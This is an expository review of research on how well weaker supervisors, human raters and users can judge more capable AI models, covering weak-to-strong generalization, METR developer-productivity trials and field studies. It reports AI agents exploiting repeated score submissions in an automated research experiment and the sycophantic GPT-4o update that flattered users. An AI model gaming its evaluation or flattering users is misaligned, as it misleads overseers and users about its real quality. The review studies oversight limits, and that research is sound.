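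Suppose oversight succeeds 60% of the time against a policy 200 points stronger than the overseer and 40% of the time against one 400 points stronger. If the difference starts at 200 points and both gain 100 points a year, success stays at 60%. If the policy instead gains 200 points a year while the overseer gains 100, the difference reaches 400 after two years and success falls to 40%. Stronger AI can therefore make evaluators more accurate in absolute terms but less able to judge the models they are meant to check.

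Developers can limit the difference in ability between a model and its judge by using each generation of models to judge the next, which Kenton and colleagues consider realistic. Human reviewers don't improve with each generation, so their accuracy will depend increasingly on the quality of the AI help they get and on whether they check it.

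## Weak supervisors and strong students

Even with AI help, the people who rate a model's work may understand it less well than the model does. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI asked what a capable model learns from such ratings. They were thinking of future models that might write a million lines of code nobody could check properly. Those models didn't exist, so the team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the future model.

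The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task. This *supervisor* then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, the best the large model can be expected to do.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and pretraining data, had no post-training, and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Because the kind of training stayed the same, the comparison across sizes is cleaner than most.

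Burns and colleagues found that students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, which they call *weak-to-strong generalization*. A large pretrained model may already know how to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task the researchers mean. But a student could also learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes.

### Performance gap recovered

To measure how much of the large model's ability the weak labels bring out, Burns and colleagues use the *performance gap recovered*:

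(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The measure is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. The gap here is between two models' scores, not between rated and actual helpfulness.

The first two rows of the table are invented. The last two come from a test in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer vision models.

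| Student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | Gap recovered | Shortfall from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, weaker | 60 | 75 | 90 | 50% | 15 |
| Invented, stronger | 60 | 76 | 95 | 46% | 19 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% | 3.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% | 10.7 |

In both pairs, the stronger student gives more right answers but recovers a smaller share of the gap and falls further short of its ceiling. A falling recovery rate therefore means that weak supervision leaves more of the model's ability unused, not that users get worse answers.

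### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of tasks. For the language tasks, they turned 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In chess, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student grows |
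|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly constant |

In chess, some large student models fine-tuned on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same models with no fine-tuning.

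Reward modelling matters most here, because the student in that task is the kind of evaluator that developers use in RLHF. If the student keeps recovering about 10% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, its shortfall grows as the ceiling rises. With a supervisor at 60 and a ceiling of 70, the student scores 61 and falls 9 points short. With a ceiling of 80, it scores 62 and falls 18 points short. This difference between a constant recovery rate and a growing shortfall may be why Burns and colleagues call the scaling "poor" in one place and "roughly constant" in another.

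The correct labels in this task are people's preference ratings. A student that recovered the whole performance gap would predict those ratings as well as a model of its size can, but the raters might still have preferred the wrong answer.

Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks, though no method worked in every setting. On language tasks, the team added a term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when the supervisor disagrees. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, they first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points.

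### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student trained to match unlimited weak labels should eventually copy its supervisor exactly and recover nothing. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have added about 5 points of recovery on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

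*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large-scale studies of language models in which adding more weakly labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the models differed greatly in capacity. The effect of student size may therefore depend on how much weak supervision each student gets.

The supervisor's labels can also serve as a rating of the student. If the supervisor marked the student's answers, it would approve each answer that matched its own. Rated helpfulness would then be the rate of agreement, and actual helpfulness the student's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, the two can differ only where the supervisor is wrong, so

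gap = share of questions where the student repeats the supervisor's mistake − share where it corrects the mistake.

If the supervisor is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, a student that repeats 26 of those mistakes and corrects 14 has a gap of 12 points. A student that repeats 18 and corrects 22 has a gap of −4 points, so the supervisor underrates it.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. They don't calculate the gap this way, but their finding implies that it narrows on the language tasks as students get larger. Reward modelling showed a similar pattern of agreement. These results are some of the clearest evidence for a narrowing gap. However, the supervisor had fixed its labels before the student answered, so no student could persuade it to change them.

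How much a student copies also depends on what the mistakes are like. The team ran several tests with artificial errors:

- When they flipped labels at random, students did far better than the labels, because there was no pattern in the errors to learn.
- When they built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its predictions exactly, the student hardly improved on it.
- When they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

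### When a student must beat its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

Each quantity is an average squared difference between two sets of scores. Charikar and colleagues call the disagreement the *misfit*.

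Suppose two answers are both worth 3 points, and the supervisor gives them 5 and 2. The student represents the answers as equivalent, so it has to give them the same score. The score closest to the supervisor's labels is 3.5.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | (2² + 1²) / 2 | 2.5 |
| Disagreement | (1.5² + 1.5²) / 2 | 2.25 |
| Student's error | (0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 | 0.25 |

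The student's mean squared error is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, because it can't represent the supervisor's arbitrary distinction between the two answers and so drops that part of the error. But it still overrates the answers by half a point on average, as the supervisor does, even though it judges each one much more accurately. A large improvement in accuracy can therefore leave the gap between rated and actual helpfulness unchanged.

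The proof relies on four conditions:

- The task is to predict a number, and squared difference is the measure of error.
- The functions the student can learn during fine-tuning form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only a network's last linear layer.
- The true scores are among those functions.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels over all cases, not just a sample.

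A second theorem relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms, which shrink as the student becomes able to get closer to the truth and as the sample grows. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), cited in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), extended the relation between misfit and gain beyond squared error.

The theorem applies to one supervisor and one student, and it does not determine what happens as students become more capable. A more capable student can come closer to the truth, which makes the conditions easier to meet. But if it can also reproduce the supervisor's labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

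Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a limit like the one in the example. In their theory, a student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during language model pretraining and found that weak-to-strong gains appeared abruptly as pretraining progressed. The student's ability to outperform its supervisor thus came from pretraining, before it received any weak labels.

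### The distance between supervisor and student

If large gaps between supervisor and student cause the trouble, developers could take several small steps instead. Burns and colleagues tried this by having the smallest model supervise a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, and so on. The method clearly improved results on chess, where recovery had fallen as the gap widened, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Reward modelling is the task most like using each generation of models to judge the next, so this result is a reason for caution about that plan.

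*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) trained a larger model on whole answers written by a small model, rather than on labels. The benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which measure how often a model's answers win against another model's.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, average win rate | Llama 3 8B, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 35.2% | 26.5% |
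| Answers from a small model before preference training | 23.4% | 14.1% |
| Answers from the same small model after preference training | 35.9% | 27.2% |
| The contrastive method | 52.7% | 41.6% |

The small models had 3 billion parameters. Copying their ordinary answers made the larger models worse, and copying their improved answers hardly helped. The contrastive method instead compares the small model before and after preference training and favours words that became more likely, so the larger model learns more from how the small model improved than from its general level of ability. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a similar approach, on the grounds that directly imitating a weaker model limits the student to a lower level of ability.

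Gains were larger when the supervisor and student were closer in size. They were also larger for bigger students, but that comparison was between a 3-billion-parameter model teaching a 7-billion one and a 1.5-billion model teaching a 3-billion one, so the supervisor changed as well.

The win rates rose by 15 to 17 points, but the same models' scores on seven tests with known answers, including GSM8K, changed by no more than about a point. A better-written answer can be more helpful without containing more correct facts, but the win rates alone would still give too favourable a picture of what the larger models had learned.

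### From easy tasks to hard ones

People can often rate easy work reliably, so developers might train a model on easy cases and hope that it generalizes to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with correct labels, which removed the supervisor's mistakes and left only the change in difficulty.

The team trained models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300 Elo, then tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. Fine-tuning improved the models' average performance across all puzzles, but on the hard ones they did no better than without it, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, accuracy generally rose when the training data included harder examples, although large models trained on easy examples often did well. The team did not run this test on reward models.

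Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, come closer with models that judge whether a program is correct. The models were trained on easy to medium problems, and part of the test set ranged from medium-hard to very hard. Most standard methods recovered only around 20% of the gap across the paper's tasks, but that figure combines familiar and unfamiliar test problems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

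*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about how reward models handle a change of dataset. The researchers trained students with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion, then tested both on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. One Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on that dataset and by 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but scored 2.61 points lower than the supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers had trained this student with their own method for preventing such losses, which keeps the model's internal representations close to their pretrained state. The method gave the best overall balance across all their comparisons, but it did not guarantee a gain on new data.

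Their results also show how unstable the recovery measure can be. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own dataset but fell short of its supervisor on another. Such large percentages arise when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor's score. If the supervisor scores 80.0 and the ceiling is 80.1, a student that scores 81.5 has recovered 1,500% of the gap with a gain of only 1.5 points.

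### Automated research on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes an Anthropic experiment that gave the problem to AI agents. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, then worked in parallel for five days and reached 97%. The models under study were small, with 0.5 billion parameters in the supervisor and 4 billion in the student.

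That figure needs some discounting, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw their score each time. The team found that the agents exploited this. On mathematics problems, for example, they discovered that the most frequent answer was often right, and picking it requires no supervision. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks, while another that the team tried worked only on mathematics.

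The team then applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system and preferences about helpfulness. The large gain from the small models did not carry over; the gain here was half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers. This was one attempt with one model, but it resembles how developers build real assistants more closely than the other tests here.

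### People as weak supervisors

A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person, mainly because the two make different mistakes. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their errors. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. If human errors are easier to copy, models supervised by people will gain less than these students did, and the artificial test in which every question contained the supervisor's verdict would be a better guide to their performance. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having third-graders supervise today's strongest models.

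The students may also have had an easier task than future models will. Their pretraining data contained plenty of human-level answers to questions like those in the tests, whereas the pretraining data of a model that surpasses people won't contain superhuman answers. The AlexNet experiment slightly reduces this concern, since the vision models were pretrained without classification labels and still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap.

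The most important difference from RLHF is that the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned to predict fixed labels on examples they had not written. In RLHF, the policy writes the answers itself, so training can steer it towards answers that the evaluator mistakenly rates highly, as happened in the overoptimization experiments.

Burns and colleagues did not train any policy against their reward models. They list as an open problem whether a reward model that generalizes well from weak labels would hold up under reinforcement learning.

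## Users' ratings compared with measured results

Field studies follow people who use AI for their own work and decisions. These people can say how much the AI helped, and researchers can compare that with a later result, such as the time a task took. By contrast, the student models in the weak-to-strong experiments learned from fixed labels, and the paid judges in the laboratory studies rated answers they would never use. Users know their tasks better than hired raters do and face the consequences of a bad answer. But researchers have less control in field studies, because users choose their own models and tasks, and both change over time.

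### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomized trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measurements of the same developers' work. The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

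The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers believed AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a 20% speed-up is well outside that range.

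Developers never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, which makes AI's effect hard to judge. These developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the recorded times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not, so they mainly misjudged what AI contributed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, a benefit that recorded times don't reflect.

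Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this setting, where the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. They think large speed-ups are possible in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### The second round

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

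| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. For example, if AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, the average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 60% of the tasks in the first half, the measured average falls to about 19%.

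METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. TFD found an overall speed-up of 6% in METR's data, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speed-up, so the 20% is closer to a high-end estimate than a best guess.

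The two rounds are evidence that AI came to help developers more, but they don't establish by how much. For the returning developers, the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, judging by the published intervals, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The withheld tasks probably also hid some of the benefit. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The ten returning developers may also differ from the six who did not return, and they had gained experience with AI as well as access to better models. Selection also affected the first trial. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

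METR's report on the second trial gives no average for what developers believed, so it is unknown whether the gap between belief and measurement changed. To have the same 39-point gap as before, the returning developers would have had to believe AI cut their time by 57%, making them about 2.3 times as fast. If they believed the cut was smaller, the gap narrowed. Researchers could calculate a gap from the developers' forecasts for each task, which are in the released data, but the missing tasks would distort it too.

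Technical workers do seem to believe that AI helps them more than it used to. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That is a 67% cut in time, which would put the gap at 49 points if the returning developers had believed the same. But the survey covered different people, who were mostly not working under trial conditions, and people may count tasks they would never have done without AI. METR therefore also asked how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that it multiplied the value by 1.3 in March 2025, looking back, and by 2 in March 2026.

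METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. It looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. If so, seeing a measured result may help people rate AI more accurately. The staff may instead have given lower estimates because they do different work.

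### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings helped produce the overly agreeable update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after complaints. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI said in a later post that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, alongside changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. In a passage quoted by Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

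Users' ratings can differ from measured results when, for example, a user shares a weak business plan and the model can either criticize it honestly or praise it.

| | Honest criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reward from user feedback | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined, with feedback given 20% of the weight | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combined, with feedback given 40% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.72 |

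Training favours praise once user feedback has more than a third of the weight, but the model's ability to spot the plan's flaws is the same whatever the weight. The episode is therefore evidence about training signals rather than capability. OpenAI changed what it rewarded in an existing model and removed the behaviour by going back to the earlier version.

Users' quick reactions helped both to train the update and to approve it, so they were unlikely to reveal a problem that users notice only after longer use. Before release, OpenAI tested promising updates on a small share of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the positive user ratings persuaded OpenAI to launch it. OpenAI said it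 would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### How agreement affects users' decisions

Flattery matters less if users discount it, so experiments have also looked at what people do after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann summarize three. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people who used one designed to avoid sycophancy. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. Sun and Wang (2026) found that agreement without flattery made people trust an AI more but hardly changed their attitudes to self-driving cars. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models did not shift attitudes on four divisive political issues, though models with stronger instructions to agree or disagree sometimes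 did.

Of these results, the one on trust comes closest to showing a widening gap, because people's opinion of the AI rose without any sign that it had helped them more. But changes in attitude can't be scored as right or wrong, and each experiment covered only a narrow range of topics.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran a broader study that included a control group. Their 1,500 participants made ten decisions each across the 30 tasks and were randomly assigned to use the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one or neither beforehand. The researchers measured *polarization*, the difference between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people are deciding how much of $10 to share with a stranger. If those leaning towards generosity give $5 on average and the others give $1, polarization is $4. If a chat moves the averages to $4 and $2, polarization falls to $2.

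The ordinary chatbot reduced polarization by 0.22 standard deviations, despite its one-sided arguments, although 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had expected it to increase polarization. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced polarization by less, so sycophancy did affect choices. But it still did not polarize people compared with having no chat (p = 0.34). Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the answers outweighed the flattery.

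The results on tasks with right answers bear most directly on the gap. The ordinary chatbot raised people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and their confidence in their decisions by 0.14. These measurements are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but belief and performance moved in the same direction, unlike in the first METR trial. On tasks without a right answer, confidence also rose by 0.12 standard deviations, but there was no way to check whether the decisions had improved.

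People were also somewhat less willing to use the more sycophantic chatbot again when that choice could affect a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). This is consistent with the GPT-4o episode, because users may give a thumbs-up to a single answer that praises their plan but trust an assistant less when they notice over a conversation that it agrees with everything.

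Higher stakes don't reliably make people harsher raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split their preference data by how much the user's claim mattered. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for validating answers rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, but among Anthropic's paid workers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Real users with something at stake may therefore be more drawn to agreement than people acting as users.

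### Code written and work finished

Several studies from 2026 measure how much software people produce with AI. They are indirect evidence, because they count work instead of asking users how helpful the AI was. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who analysed records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After the companies introduced AI agents, these measures changed:

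- Lines of code rose by 30%, and requests to merge code rose by 23%.
- The time from a merge request to its acceptance rose by 49%.
- The share of requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled.
- The rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly.

The records don't show what developers believed about AI, and code volume is not a rating, though a developer who judged AI by the amount of code it wrote would overrate it here. More requests for changes could mean that the code was worse or that reviewers had become more careful. The comparison is between working with and without agents, so it doesn't show whether newer models did better than older ones.

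*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar pattern in the company Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per merge request grew several times faster. In a separate 2025 survey, most developers said AI had boosted their work. Because the survey and the Faros AI data come from different sources, they can't be used together to measure the gap between rated and actual helpfulness.

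One study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), does compare models. It uses the 19 days in June 2026 when a US export control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Most of the 297 developers Hua followed switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, developers merged 1.4 percentage points more of their code changes within a week, but the confidence interval (−1.4 to +4.3) includes zero. Five ordinary model upgrades showed no clear increase either (−0.9 points, from −1.9 to +0.2).

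Hua concludes that the better model did not get more work done, but merging is a poor measure of work done. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge was therefore closer to a user's own approval than to an independent check. Before the upgrades, developers already merged 94.5% of their changes within a week, so the rate could rise by at most 5.5 points.

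Users approved the work of both models almost equally often, and approval can be treated as a rating. If Fable 5's code was correct more often, as its benchmark score suggests, users overrated it less than they overrated Opus 4.8. If it was no better in real projects, the gap stayed the same. Hua's main measures don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they don't test whether the merged code worked. Developers also used Fable 5 for only 27% of their changes after access returned, which dilutes any measured difference between the models.

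### Field data that would show a trend

To show a trend, a study would need the same users, tasks and outcome measure across at least two generations of models, along with the users' own ratings. One pilot experiment comes close to meeting the first three requirements. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them up to eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covered only one task, and METR publishes notes like this one with less review than its full reports.

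Comparing two models also avoids the problem that weakened METR's second trial, since nobody has to work without AI. Each participant could use both models on different tasks, and researchers could then ask how much faster they had worked with the newer model than with the older one. If participants said 2.5 times and the measured figure was 1.8, the newer model would be more overrated than the older one, whatever the size of the gap for either. If they said 1.5 times, the gap would have shifted in the other direction.

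Measuring only speed would miss faults that appear later, so reviewers who don't know which model helped should also judge the finished work. Participants should do a fixed set of tasks as well as some of their own. The study should test both models during the same months, so that participants' growing experience with AI isn't mistaken for an effect of the newer model.

Such a study would have to be large. The interval for METR's returning developers is 47 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 22 times as much data.
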